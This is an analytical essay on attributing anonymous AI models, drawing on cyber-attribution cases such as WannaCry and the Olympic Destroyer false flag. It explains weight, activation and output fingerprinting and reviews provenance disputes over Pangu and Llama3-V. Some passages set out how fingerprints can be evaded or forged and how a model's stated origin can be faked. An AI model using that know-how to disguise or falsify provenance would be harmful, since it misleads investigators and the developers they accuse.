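People who guess at the makers of anonymous AI models tend to skip the clustering stage. They attributed Hunter Alpha to DeepSeek because of a few resemblances, but it was Xiaomi's. By Unit 42's standards, one release would usually be too little evidence even for an activity cluster. Zhipu AI's Pony Alpha had also appeared anonymously, weeks earlier and with "Alpha" in its name. An analyst who grouped the two models by their anonymity, timing and names would have put two rival companies in one cluster.

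A provisional label would let analysts record what they know about a developer without accusing anyone. Hunter Alpha could have been MOD-SVC-0001, where MOD means a model release and SVC means that the public could reach it only through an online service. An open-weight model would have a different tag, because analysts can examine its weights directly. Unit 42's tags for motive would be less useful, since analysts can seldom tell from a model why its developer built it. Analysts could have recorded the suspicion that DeepSeek built Hunter Alpha in a separate field, marked low confidence, and replaced it when Xiaomi came forward.

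The Diamond Model's corners need some changes. The developer takes the adversary's place, the model itself is the capability, and the chips and servers are the infrastructure. A release usually has no victim, so analysts lose one corner and everything they would normally learn from the choice of targets. These features could go into the record:

| Feature | What it could suggest | How it could mislead |
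|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens | Two models share an ancestor or a developer | Anyone can copy one from an open-weight model |
| Output habits, such as phrasing, refusals and the stated end of the training data | Similar training | Distillation and shared training data can pass them on |
| Serving infrastructure, such as server addresses and error messages | The same company runs both models | A cloud provider or a service like OpenRouter may sit in between |
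| Chip purchases | Who could have afforded to train the model | Developers can rent chips or buy through others |
| Hiring | Which company was building a team for such a model | Staff take their habits with them when they change jobs |

The weight given to each clue should depend on the question, as it does for malware. A tokenizer is strong evidence of which earlier models a model descends from, but much weaker evidence of who released it. Hiring would have been an ambiguous clue for Hunter Alpha, because the leader of the Xiaomi team had previously worked at DeepSeek. Chip purchases and hiring are also mostly evidence about projects rather than releases. To connect a release with a suspected training site, analysts would need evidence linked to both, such as an internal document or an engineer who worked at the site.

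A merge should require matches at more than one corner, including at least one that is hard to copy. If two anonymous models had the same unusual fault in an unpublished tokenizer, and their servers returned the same custom error message, analysts could reasonably put them in one cluster. A similar writing style and the same advertised size would not be enough. Analysts should also look for evidence against the merge, as Umur Ozkul did with Hunter Alpha, and write down their reasons so that others can undo a mistake. To replace the label with a company's name, they would need stronger evidence, such as confirmation from the service that hosted the model. Statistical fingerprints might also help, if their error rates are known.

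Clusters of models would still be less reliable than clusters of intrusions, because there are few releases to compare. Mandiant could work out APT1's habits from well over a hundred victims, but a developer may release only a handful of models in a year and deliberately change them each time. Suppose an analyst compares 20 traits across three anonymous models from unrelated companies, and each trait occurs in half of all models. Each trait has a one in eight chance of appearing in all three, so the analyst should expect the models to share two or three traits by chance. With ten models, the expected number falls to about 0.02. Coincidences are more common than this in practice, because developers copy one another's methods.

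Asking a model more questions gives a more precise description of its habits, but even a million answers wouldn't show that another model with the same habits came from the same company. Analysts may also have little time. Unit 42 normally wants six months of observation, whereas Xiaomi and Zhipu both claimed their models within about a week. These claims let analysts check whether they were right, which they can't do for most intrusions. If analysts recorded their guesses before each announcement, they could eventually measure which features are useful for attribution.

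AI agents leave many more traces than model releases do, so analysts might be able to cluster their acts nearly as well as they cluster intrusions. But the underlying model would be a bad basis for grouping them. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun used several models, so analysts who sorted by model would have split him into several actors and mixed each of them up with other customers of the same company. The agent's accounts and his particular setup would have been better features to compare.

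## Malware code similarity and model fingerprints

Analysts often connect an attack with a known group because the malware shares code with the group's earlier tools. ESET relied partly on such similarities to attribute the attack in Poland, while CERT Polska considered them too weak. Researchers do something similar when they trace a new model to the earlier model it came from, but they compare the models' weights or answers instead of code.

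Programmers write malware as source code, which a program called a compiler turns into the machine code that computers run. Investigators usually find only the machine code. They search it for functions (blocks of code that each do one job) that also occur in older malware, for passwords and encryption keys the programmer has used before, and for traces of the compiler. A match is stronger evidence if few other people could have produced it. The security company McAfee found the same encryption library in several families of North Korean malware, but the library came from CodeProject, a public website for programmers. The FBI had a much better clue linking two bank robberies, because the intruders at a bank in Africa had used the same unpublished 24-character password as the intruders at Bangladesh's central bank.

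### The WannaCry overlap

On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry began encrypting files and demanding payment in Bitcoin. It reached hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries. Three days later Neel Mehta, a researcher at Google, posted the identifiers of two malware samples on Twitter. One was a February 2017 version of WannaCry. The other was a 2015 sample of Contopee, a tool used by the Lazarus group, which had attacked Sony Pictures and stolen $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank.

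Both samples contained a function that imitated the start of an encrypted connection. When a browser opens such a connection, it sends the server a list of short codes for the encryption methods it supports. The malware stored a table of 75 of these codes. Each time it contacted its operators' server, it sent 12, 18, 24, 30 or 36 of them, picked at random, so its traffic looked ordinary and kept changing.

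byte-atlas' *Quick analysis write-up on the "link" between Lazarus and WannaCry* (2017) objected that the function looked like a normal generator of such greetings, with codes that probably came from OpenSSL, a free encryption library. The codes are indeed public. But OpenSSL has more than 300 of them, according to Symantec's *WannaCry ransomware attacks show strong links to Lazarus group*, and there are about 10<sup>72</sup> ways to choose 75 codes from 300. Two programmers would not arrive at the same selection by chance. They might both have copied it from some other program, though, so investigators had to find out where else the table occurred.

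The FBI eventually identified 19 samples that used the table in the same way, and all of them had other links to WannaCry or Lazarus. Other Lazarus tools, including three samples from the Sony attack, contained the table but didn't use it. The FBI's explanation was that the programmers built their tools from a common library and left the table in by mistake. An outsider who copied a useful function would have had little reason to copy a table that did nothing. Inserting a function into finished machine code is also hard, because other parts of the program refer to fixed positions in it. The FBI concluded that the people who wrote all these samples very likely had access to the same unpublished source code.

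That conclusion depends on how much malware the investigators had collected, since the code might also appear in programs they had never seen. The argument can also become circular if analysts assign new samples to Lazarus because of the shared code and then cite those samples as proof that only Lazarus uses it. Someone might also have planted the code to frame the group. The security company Kaspersky thought this possible but improbable, and noted that later versions of WannaCry no longer contained the code. Someone planting evidence would presumably have kept it in those versions, where investigators were most likely to look.

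The version that did the damage in May no longer contained the main clue, so investigators had to show that the same people had written the early and late versions. The encryption functions were nearly identical, and the passwords inside the programs were "wcry@123", "wcry@2016" and "WNcry@2ol7". The ransom notes in the two later versions both listed "Messi" as their author. Someone had edited the older note for 156 minutes and the newer one for four, which suggests that the newer note was adapted from the older one. The programmers had compiled all three versions with Visual C++ 6.0, a tool from 1998 that also produced most 32-bit malware attributed to North Korea. The FBI treats the shared compiler as a similarity rather than proof, because other programmers still like it.

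Shared source code also didn't prove that Lazarus had carried out the attacks. Symantec's *Two Possible Links Tie Wannacry Ransomware to Lazarus Group* called the connection loose. Symantec had found Lazarus tools on machines with early versions of WannaCry, but could not confirm that the tools had been used to spread it. The company later established that attackers in March and April had spread WannaCry with a modified Lazarus tool, and that another program they used contacted the same server as two older Lazarus tools. Symantec then judged it highly likely that Lazarus was responsible, but said the technical details did not allow it to name a country.

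The FBI linked Lazarus to North Korea mainly through servers and email accounts. In 2016, someone using a North Korean internet address connected to a server that later controlled an early WannaCry sample. In the three weeks before the attack, someone at another North Korean address visited the blog of a researcher who was studying the Windows flaw that WannaCry exploited. Many security professionals probably read that blog too, so the visits are useful evidence only in combination with the other links.

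The US government publicly blamed North Korea in December 2017. At the White House briefing, a reporter remarked that an order from the country's leadership would not necessarily be visible in the code. Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser, agreed. He said the government had used classified material and that attribution took "gumshoe work" as well as code analysis. Prosecutors later charged Park Jin Hyok, a programmer who had worked for Chosun Expo for over a decade, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*. The FBI describes the company as a front for the North Korean government.

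### Comparing weights and activations

A model fingerprint is a measurable trait of a model's weights or outputs that helps identify the model or its ancestors. Training from scratch starts with random weights, so two models trained separately end up with different weights even if they give similar answers. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so the parent model remains recognisable. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes these intrinsic fingerprints from marks that an owner adds deliberately. Which kind an investigator can use depends largely on how much of the suspect model they can access.

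With two open-weight models, the obvious test is to compare the weights one by one. But it is possible to reorder and rescale a model's weights without changing its answers, and *FNF* (2026) notes that this defeats simple comparisons. HuRef, a method that Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, deals with reordering by multiplying matrices together. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which contains attention matrices, tables of weights that govern how much each token draws on the others. If someone reorders the columns of two of these matrices, W<sub>Q</sub> and W<sub>K</sub>, in the same way, the effect is to multiply both by a permutation matrix P, which then cancels out of their product:

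$$(W_Q P)(W_K P)^\top = W_Q P P^\top W_K^\top = W_Q W_K^\top$$

Investigators can compare these products between models, whatever order the weights are in.

Another approach uses singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. They also stay the same when someone reorders the rows or columns. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the singular values of gate matrices, which adjust the signals inside a layer. Investigators need only the file of weights and don't have to run the model. The test found high similarity between related models and clearly separated unrelated ones. But *Who Built This Model?* (2026) cites research showing that models with the same architecture tend to develop weights with a common structure, so investigators should expect some resemblance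 even between unrelated models.

*REEF* (2024) compares activations instead, the numbers that a model's layers produce while it processes a text. The investigator gives both models the same 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a public test of truthfulness, and records the activations at a chosen layer. For each model, the investigator then makes a table of how similar the activations are for every pair of questions. After centring, which removes the averages, the two tables have the entries K<sub>ij</sub> and L<sub>ij</sub> for questions i and j, and the score is

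$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2\;\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

The numerator of centred kernel alignment (CKA) multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator scales the total so that a perfect match scores 1. The tables describe questions rather than individual weights, so CKA works even if the models differ in size or someone has reordered the weights in one of them.

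*REEF* reported an average score of 0.9930 between corresponding layers of a model and its descendants, and low scores for unrelated models. REEF did less well when *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), which presents a competing method, tested it on 34 models. REEF ranked the true parent first in 15 of 22 cases and among the top three in 21. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and the version Alibaba had fine-tuned to follow instructions scored only 0.816 at the layer tested, so a threshold of 0.9 at that layer would have missed an openly acknowledged descendant.

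REEF also has an AUC of 0.95 or 0.97 on the benchmark, depending on the set of comparisons. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

### Comparing answers

If a model is only available through an online service, investigators have to work from its answers, as people did with Hunter Alpha. LLMmap sends the model chosen prompts and feeds the answers to a classifier trained on known models. The classifier may recognise an old model under a new name, but it has no correct label for a model that nobody has seen before. PhyloLM borrows a technique from genetics. It treats models' continuations of a set of fixed texts like genes, calculates the distance between each pair of models and draws a family tree. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Li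 and colleagues, 2025) estimates how sensitive a model's answers are to small changes in the input. This sensitivity may reveal more about the weights than the answers do.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) turns similarity into a statistical test. The investigator puts the same prompts to the suspect model, the candidate parent and a group of control models that can't be the parent. Suppose the candidate gives the same output as the suspect on a share p<sub>f</sub> of T prompts, and a control does so on a share p<sub>c</sub>. A standard z-test for the difference is

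$$z=\frac{p_f-p_c}{\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)/T}}$$

where p̄ is the average of the two shares. If the candidate agrees with the suspect on 62% of 1,000 prompts and the control agrees on 56%, z is about 2.7. A gap that large in the candidate's favour would arise by luck only about 3 times in 1,000 if the two models were really equally similar to the suspect.

The result is reliable only if the controls are well chosen. Suppose the suspect model and the candidate parent were both trained on large amounts of Chinese text, while the controls were trained mostly on English. The candidate could easily resemble the suspect more than the controls do without being its parent, and testing more prompts would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

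### Marks planted by the owner

An owner who wants to recognise copies of a model can prepare before releasing it. In instructional fingerprinting, the owner fine-tunes the model to give a particular odd answer to each secret prompt, later sends those prompts to any suspect model, and counts the expected answers. If an unrelated model had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of giving each expected answer, its chance of getting three out of three right would be one in a billion. Scalable fingerprints use many such prompt-answer pairs, so the owner can reveal a few in one dispute and keep others for the next.

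If a suspect model gives the right answer to an unguessable prompt, that is strong evidence of copying, provided that the owner planted the prompt and answer in advance and kept them secret. Fingerprints can also be forged. A wrong answer doesn't rule out copying, because the copy may have lost the fingerprint. The method also can't identify models whose owners never planted a fingerprint, which may include the models that most need identifying.

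Fingerprints in weights and activations generally survive light fine-tuning, since most of the weights barely change. Long further training or merging with another model weakens them. A planted mark can disappear sooner because it depends on a few memorised answers. An operator can change a model's style without any training. *FNF* compared patterns of activity inside models and recognised their shared origins even after its researchers had reordered and rescaled the models. Changes to the layers are harder to handle. The developers of SOLAR-10.7B expanded Mistral-7B from 32 layers to 48, so the layers no longer match one to one. Researchers also tend to test only the disguises they have thought of, so their results may overstate how well fingerprints work against a determined copier.

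### Testing 200 possible parents

Accuracy also depends on how many suspects an investigator tests. Suppose that a new model has one true parent among 200 candidates, and that a test catches the true parent 95% of the time and wrongly matches each innocent candidate 1% of the time. On average, it will match 199 × 0.01, or about two innocent candidates, and 0.95 true parents. The share of matches that are right is therefore

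$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+1.99}\approx 32\%$$

There is also an 86% chance that at least one innocent candidate will match.

The usual remedy, called the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false match below about 5%, the investigator allows each candidate a false-positive rate of only 0.05/200, or 0.025%. The price is that a stricter test also misses more true parents. If the scores of true parents and innocent candidates follow bell curves of equal width, the figures change like this:

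| False-positive rate per candidate | Innocent matches on average | Chance of catching the true parent | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 95% | 32% |
| 0.025% | 0.05 | 69% | 93% |

With the z-test, the stricter rate requires a score of about 3.5, so the result of 2.7 would no longer be enough. The investigator would need about 1,630 prompts instead of 1,000 to reach 3.5 with the same percentages. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* reduces the number of comparisons by first finding the most similar model among all the candidates and controls. If this is a control, the test ends without naming a parent. Otherwise, the test checks whether the leading candidate beats all the others by a large enough margin, with a correction for the number of comparisons. Neither correction helps if the list omits the true parent but includes another of its descendants,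 because that descendant may match as a result of the shared ancestry.

The invented test is better than REEF was on the 34 models. With an AUC of 0.97, roughly six of the 199 innocent candidates would outscore the true parent. Proving that a test has a false-positive rate as low as 0.025% is also difficult. By a common rule of thumb, a test that makes no mistakes in n independent trials could still have a true error rate as high as 3/n. Researchers would therefore need to test about 12,000 unrelated pairs without a false match. *Beyond QA Matching* scored 411 pairs for REEF, and many of them shared a model, so they were not independent.

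### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights, on 30 June 2025. Four days later an account called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub that reported an "extraordinary correlation" with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), takes the four attention matrices in each layer and calculates how widely the weights in each one vary:

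$$\sigma_l^M=\mathrm{std}(M_l)$$

Here M is one of the four kinds of matrix, l is the layer and std is the standard deviation. This gives four sequences of numbers for each model, with one number per layer. The method rescales each sequence to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and then compares the two models. Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, far above the usual range, according to Efficient Ops, in *Are Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen‑2.5 14B Model Really Identical?*

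Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab said the next day that it had not made the model by further training another company's model. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) reports that the lab cited its architectural innovations and called Pangu the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab also acknowledged that it had referenced other open-source code. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy.

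The accusers' statistic reduces a matrix with millions of weights to one number, and the rescaling removes more information. For example, the sequences 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5, 7, 9 become identical after rescaling because both rise in equal steps. If the spread of weights changes smoothly from layer to layer in many models, unrelated models could also be highly correlated. To find out how unusual a correlation of 0.927 is, investigators would need to compare many pairs of independently trained models with similar architectures.

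Huawei's arguments don't settle the matter either. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), the company's technical report, describes a new way of dividing the model's "experts" into groups. Experts are parts of a model that are used selectively, so each token needs only a small fraction of the weights. But they normally sit outside the attention matrices, so a developer could take the attention weights from an older model and build new experts around them. The choice of chips doesn't matter either, because developers can continue training someone else's model on their own hardware. Shared open-source code could explain a similar design, but it wouldn't explain similar weights, because the code doesn't contain them.

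The correlation was a good reason to investigate but not enough to prove the accusation. Both models have open weights, so anyone can compare their matrix products or activations. Huawei could also publish copies of the weights from early in training, which would show whether the model started from random numbers. Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which disclosed this in its article on the dispute, *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags*.

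### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

A simpler kind of evidence decided an earlier dispute. On 29 May 2024 Siddharth Sharma, Aksh Garg and Mustafa Aljadery announced Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. They claimed it performed about as well as leading commercial models and that anyone could train it for under $500. A GitHub user then posted a long list of similarities between Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model by Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest, according to Plagiarism Today's *Stanford University Students Accused of Plagiarizing AI Model*.

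Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code* reports that Llama3-V and MiniCPM had the same structure and configuration file. Llama3-V's developers could have copied those from public files and still trained their own weights. But Llama3-V could also read the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, ancient Chinese texts that the MiniCPM researchers had scanned and annotated word by word. Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model* reports that Liu Zhiyuan of Tsinghua said his team had never published this data and that Llama3-V made the same mistakes as MiniCPM.

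The shared mistakes are the strongest part of this evidence, because two models might learn separately to read a character correctly but are unlikely to make the same series of odd errors. The data was also unpublished, which rules out the easiest innocent explanation, much as the unpublished source code did for WannaCry. BestHub's *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model*, a less reliable source, adds that the differences between the two sets of weights looked like random noise centred near zero. That would be strong evidence of copying if someone repeated the comparison and got the same result.

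Garg and Sharma, who were Stanford undergraduates, apologised on 3 June for failing to credit the Chinese researchers. They conceded that their architecture was "very similar", according to South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project*. ScheerPost's *Stanford University Team Issues Apology Over Allegations of Copying Chinese Project* (2024) reports that they also said Aljadery, who wasn't at Stanford, had written the code and that they had lost contact with him. A fingerprint could connect Llama3-V with MiniCPM, but it could not show which of the three authors had done the copying or what the others knew.

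### Why lineage doesn't identify the developer

Model lineage is the record of which earlier models a model was copied, fine-tuned, merged or distilled from. The makers of those earlier models may have had nothing to do with the new one. Shared malware code is more useful for finding a culprit because a hacking group usually keeps its source code to itself, so anyone who has the code is either a member or got it from one. Thousands of people may have downloaded an open-weight model such as Qwen, so descent from it hardly narrows the list of suspects. If a new model descended from weights that a company had never released, the list would be much shorter, limited to the company, its partners and whoever might have stolen the weights.

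A match doesn't show the direction of copying either. Two models may both descend from a third, and MiniCPM-Llama3-V was built on Meta's Llama 3. Traces of Llama 3 in both models therefore wouldn't have shown that one was copied from the other. Investigators needed something that MiniCPM had and Llama 3 lacked, such as the errors in reading the bamboo slips. Release dates can help show which model came first, though a company may finish a model long before releasing it.

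Distillation leaves weaker traces than copying because none of the original model's weights end up in the new one. Suppose a company takes an open-weight model from Alibaba and trains it on answers from a closed American model. Comparing weights would link the new model to Alibaba's model but not to the American one. The new model might pick up some of the closed model's phrases and mistakes, but it could also have learned those from answers that people had posted online. Output tests can't easily distinguish deliberate distillation from this kind of exposure, so a company that suspects distillation also examines the logs of the accounts that queried its model.

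## False flags in cyberspace and false provenance in AI models

Shared code and matching fingerprints are useful clues only if nobody planted them. A false flag is evidence planted to make investigators blame someone else. Researchers have analyzed in unusual detail the false flag in Olympic Destroyer, the malware that struck the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, in February 2018.

### The attack on the opening ceremony

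The attackers loaded the malware onto the network of an IT supplier to the Games at about 6:24pm on 9 February. They began wiping its computers at about 7:42pm, during the opening ceremony, according to a later US Department of Justice indictment. Display screens and wi-fi failed, and the Games' website went down, so visitors couldn't print their tickets. The malware also stopped the ski lifts and gates at a nearby resort. Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* concludes that this was deliberate, because the attackers had released the malware there from the server that ran the lifts.

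Olympic Destroyer stole passwords, used them to copy itself to other computers, erased files in shared folders for an hour and then left each machine unable to restart. It did not erase itself. People uploaded samples to a public malware-scanning site the same day, and Kaspersky suspected that its creators had wanted this.

Researchers soon found clues pointing to three different countries. The routine that erased files closely resembled one used by Lazarus, the North Korean group behind WannaCry. The security company Intezer matched some of the password-stealing code to APT3, a group that analysts widely consider Chinese. According to the journalist Andy Greenberg, speaking on the podcast Darknet Diaries, CrowdStrike saw similarities with ransomware that Russian hackers had used.

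Several of these clues were weak even apart from any deception. Kaspersky found that two of the password-stealing components resembled other malware only because they were built on Mimikatz, a free tool. Other researchers had noticed that Olympic Destroyer deleted backups much like NotPetya, a destructive program that had spread from Ukraine in 2017, but security blogs had already published the commands involved. Microsoft said the malware exploited a particular Windows flaw, then withdrew the claim a few days later. Five days after the attack, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) judged that the overlaps had produced many leads but no conclusive attribution, and that the odd mixture might itself be a false flag.

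### The forged Rich header

The best clue was the Rich header, a hidden record that Microsoft's tools add to a Windows program when they assemble the finished file. It lists the tools used and how many pieces of the program each one produced. Kaspersky's comparison system matched the header in Olympic Destroyer's wiper to an identical one in Lazarus malware. No other file known to the company, clean or malicious, had the same header. The shared code in WannaCry had been convincing because it was rare, and by that standard the matching header was excellent evidence against North Korea.

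Igor Sumenkov, a Kaspersky researcher who knew these headers well, then compared the header with the program it was supposed to describe. The header listed Visual Studio 6, a set of tools from the 1990s, and three source files in the programming language C++. But the wiper referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and it had startup code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. Kaspersky built an almost identical program with the 2010 tools and got a different header, with 14 C++ items and no entries from Visual Studio 6. Someone had copied the wiper's header from a Lazarus file.

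A second copy of the wiper, uploaded from France on the day of the attack, supported this conclusion. Its header looked genuine, and its recorded build time was 10:42am GMT, or 7:42pm in Korea, which is when the indictment says the wiping began at the IT supplier. Kaspersky thinks the attackers rushed out a faster version during the attack and forgot to forge the header. A build time is also easy to fake, but a forger would have had little reason to fake this one while leaving out the false header.

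The forgery showed that somebody had tried to frame Lazarus, but didn't identify them. It didn't strictly clear North Korea either, since Lazarus could have planted a clumsy fake against itself to look framed. Kaspersky thought this unlikely, because the plan would have depended on researchers being skilled enough to find the header and recognize it as fake. Two other details also fitted Lazarus badly. Lazarus protected parts of its malware with passwords of more than 30 characters, whereas the password here was "123", and Kim Jong-un's sister was a guest at the ceremony.

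Anyone with the file can repeat Kaspersky's comparison, so the finding doesn't depend on trusting a Russian company in a case with a Russian suspect. Kaspersky declined to name a culprit. It had traced a control server in Argentina to a Bulgarian reseller, and the buyer to a Norwegian address belonging to a commercial service that hides its customers' locations. The trail ended at a small network in Kazakhstan. A Russian-speaking group called Sofacy had used the same services before, but anyone with some bitcoin could use them, including someone who wanted to frame Sofacy.

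### From phishing emails to Unit 74455

Michael Matonis, an analyst at FireEye, set the malware aside and looked at how the attackers had got in. Since November 2017 they had been emailing infected Word documents to people connected with the Games. Matonis searched for similar documents and found a few that used the same disguising tool and shared other traits. Some of them targeted Ukrainian companies, government agencies and LGBT activists. He then listed the internet domains that the documents contacted, every address those domains had ever used, and the other domains connected with those addresses. After following a few of these connections, he recognised account-loginserve.com, which the FBI had published in a warning about the hackers who broke into US state election boards in 2016.

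Darknet Diaries calls this domain the smoking gun, which slightly overstates the evidence. The link ran through several steps, and unrelated customers of a hosting company can use the same address at different times. A forger who had read the FBI's warning could also have rented an address with a suitable history. But he would have had to do that months before the Games and spend the time until then attacking Ukrainian targets that interest Russia. In July 2018 US prosecutors blamed the election-board intrusions on Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, which completed the link from the domain to an organisation.

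On 15 October 2020, more than two and a half years after the Games, a grand jury in Pittsburgh charged six officers of Unit 74455 over Olympic Destroyer, NotPetya and other attacks. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive* (2020) accuses Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin of writing parts of Olympic Destroyer. Anatoliy Kovalev, another of the six, already faced charges over the election intrusions.

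The indictment also alleges that the officers analysed Lazarus malware in the months before the attack to mimic it, and that shortly after releasing their own, they logged into a server in Moscow to look for news of the damage. Nobody could learn this from the wiper. Greenberg assumes that US or allied intelligence had got inside the unit's networks, which is plausible, but the indictment doesn't explain how prosecutors knew. The charges remain unproven, and a grand jury can bring charges without the defendants present.

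The alleged motive fits the evidence less well than the rest of the case does. Prosecutors say the campaign was a response to the suspension of Russia's Olympic committee on 5 December 2017 over doping, but they also say the phishing began about a month earlier. The officers may have been angry about the earlier penalties or have expected the new one.

Britain made its own accusation on 19 October, the day the US announced the charges. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) says the unit tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese hackers. It reports "high confidence" that the unit was "almost certainly (95%+)" responsible, combining confidence and likelihood in a way that US analysts' rules forbid.

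### What a forger has to get right

Rarity normally makes a clue stronger, but the possibility of forgery limits how strong it can get. Let c be the chance that someone else's malware matches Lazarus by coincidence, and f the chance that someone else planted the match. If Lazarus's own malware always matches, finding a match multiplies the odds that Lazarus is guilty by

$$\frac{1}{c+f}$$

Suppose such a match would occur by coincidence one time in a million. Without forgery, it would multiply by a million the odds that the matching group was responsible. If 2% of other attackers plant such matches, it multiplies those odds by only about 50, and a rarer clue wouldn't help. The 2% is invented, but the true figure isn't zero. Kaspersky had reported a year earlier that Lazarus had planted signs of a Russian origin in attacks on banks.

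Three clues planted in the same file are hardly better evidence than one. If they were independent and each multiplied the odds by 50, together they would multiply the odds by 125,000. But one forger can plant all three, so the right figure may still be close to 50. Investigators therefore gain most from sources that the forger could not alter while faking the file. The attackers who built Olympic Destroyer controlled everything in the wiper and still made its header contradict its code. They also needed their servers, earlier targets and private conduct to match the false story, but these matched Unit 74455.

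The same officers also used simpler disguises. NotPetya looked like extortion because it encrypted files and demanded $300. But according to the indictment, its operators could not restore the files of anyone who paid, so the program did not work as its ransom note claimed. In emails, the officers posed as an Olympic vice-president, South Korea's counter-terrorism centre and a German journalist. These personas only had to be believed until the recipient opened an attachment. The officers also used other people's tools. One email fetched an image in which they had hidden code, using a free program released eight days earlier.

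Records of internet connections can mislead too. Some of the traffic in the Olympic case passed through North Korean servers, according to Darknet Diaries, and North Korean addresses also helped the FBI connect WannaCry with Pyongyang. An address is better evidence when it recurs over a long period and alongside email accounts and other records, as it did in the WannaCry case.

This is only limited comfort, for two reasons. First, a forger who only wants to cause doubt doesn't have to be consistent. Clues pointing to North Korea, China and Russia in the same program couldn't all be right, but they kept careful companies from naming anyone. Second, we only know about the false flags that were exposed, because one that fooled everyone would be recorded as a correct attribution. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) points out that a mistaken US accusation against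 North Korea could have led to sanctions or even war.

### A model that names the wrong maker

The closest AI equivalent of a false name is a chatbot that identifies itself as another company's product. This need not be deliberate. Language models learn from text, and the internet contains many published conversations in which a chatbot gives its name. A developer who trains a model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation, may also pass on the name. The company running a service can also put a name in the hidden instructions that the model receives before each conversation. A chatbot could therefore give another company's name because of careless data collection, distillation, a customer's branding or an attempt to frame a rival.

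Investigators can partly separate these explanations by checking the statement against the model, much as Sumenkov checked the header against the code. Repeating the question won't help. If the weights are open, investigators can run the model without the operator's instructions. If the false name disappears, it came from the instructions. If it remains, they can compare the weights and the tokenizer with those of the company named. A mismatch would rule out simple copying but not accident or deceit, because stray training data and deliberate fine-tuning can both make a model give a false name. To tell those two apart, investigators would need the training data or the developers' messages. If the model is available only online, they may be unable to do even the first check.

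Deceit about a model's origin also usually differs from the deceit in Olympic Destroyer. Llama3-V's developers hid their model's real parent model rather than inventing a false one. Nobody showed in that dispute, or in those over Hunter Alpha and Pangu, that a developer had planted evidence to get another company blamed, so planted provenance remains a hypothetical threat as far as these cases go.

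That isn't surprising, since companies that release a model usually want the credit for it. The motive to fake a model's origin would be stronger after an agreement to ban certain models. A developer who leaked a banned model might want it to look like a rival's, and a government might want a pretext to accuse another government.

Such a forger would find some clues much easier to fake than others. This ranking is a judgement, from cheapest to most expensive:

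| Clue | What faking it would take | What would still be hard to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Name on the release, or the name the model gives | An account, a line of instructions or a little fine-tuning | Almost everything else |
| Tokenizer | Copying a public one before training begins | Weights |
| Style and typical mistakes | Training on many of the other model's answers | Rare errors, and behaviour on unusual questions |
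| Similarity of weights | Building on the other company's model, which is easy if it is open | Evidence of who did the building |
| Secret prompts and answers planted by an owner | Learning the secret | The owner's dated records |
| Records of training, payments and chip use | Deceiving or corrupting several organisations | Consistency between their records |
| Digital signature | Stealing the signer's private key | The signer's own account of what it released |

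Weights are the difficult case because a model's lineage doesn't identify its developer. A forger who wants to implicate Alibaba can train one of its open models further, and the resulting model will carry a genuine Alibaba fingerprint. If the parent model's weights are secret, the forger has to steal them first.

### False claims of ownership

The accuser may forge the evidence. A dishonest accuser can question an innocent developer's model, record any odd answers, and then claim to have secretly planted those prompts and answers beforehand.

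Three matches out of three prompts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring on an innocent model, are strong evidence only if the accuser chose the prompts before testing. An accuser who tries 100,000 prompts on an innocent model can expect about 100 matches, and could show a judge only those. The judge would see the same kind of evidence in both cases, so the judge needs to know how the accuser chose the prompts.

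Owners can guard against this suspicion by recording the prompts and answers before releasing a model. The owner computes a short code from the list with a standard mathematical function and publishes the code with a date. The code doesn't reveal the list, but any later change to the list would produce a different code. In a dispute, the owner reveals the list, and anyone can check that it produces the published code. A dishonest owner could still publish thousands of codes for different lists and later reveal only the one that happens to match, so a judge should ask how many codes the owner published. The judge should also test the prompts on unrelated models, in case the supposedly odd answers are common.

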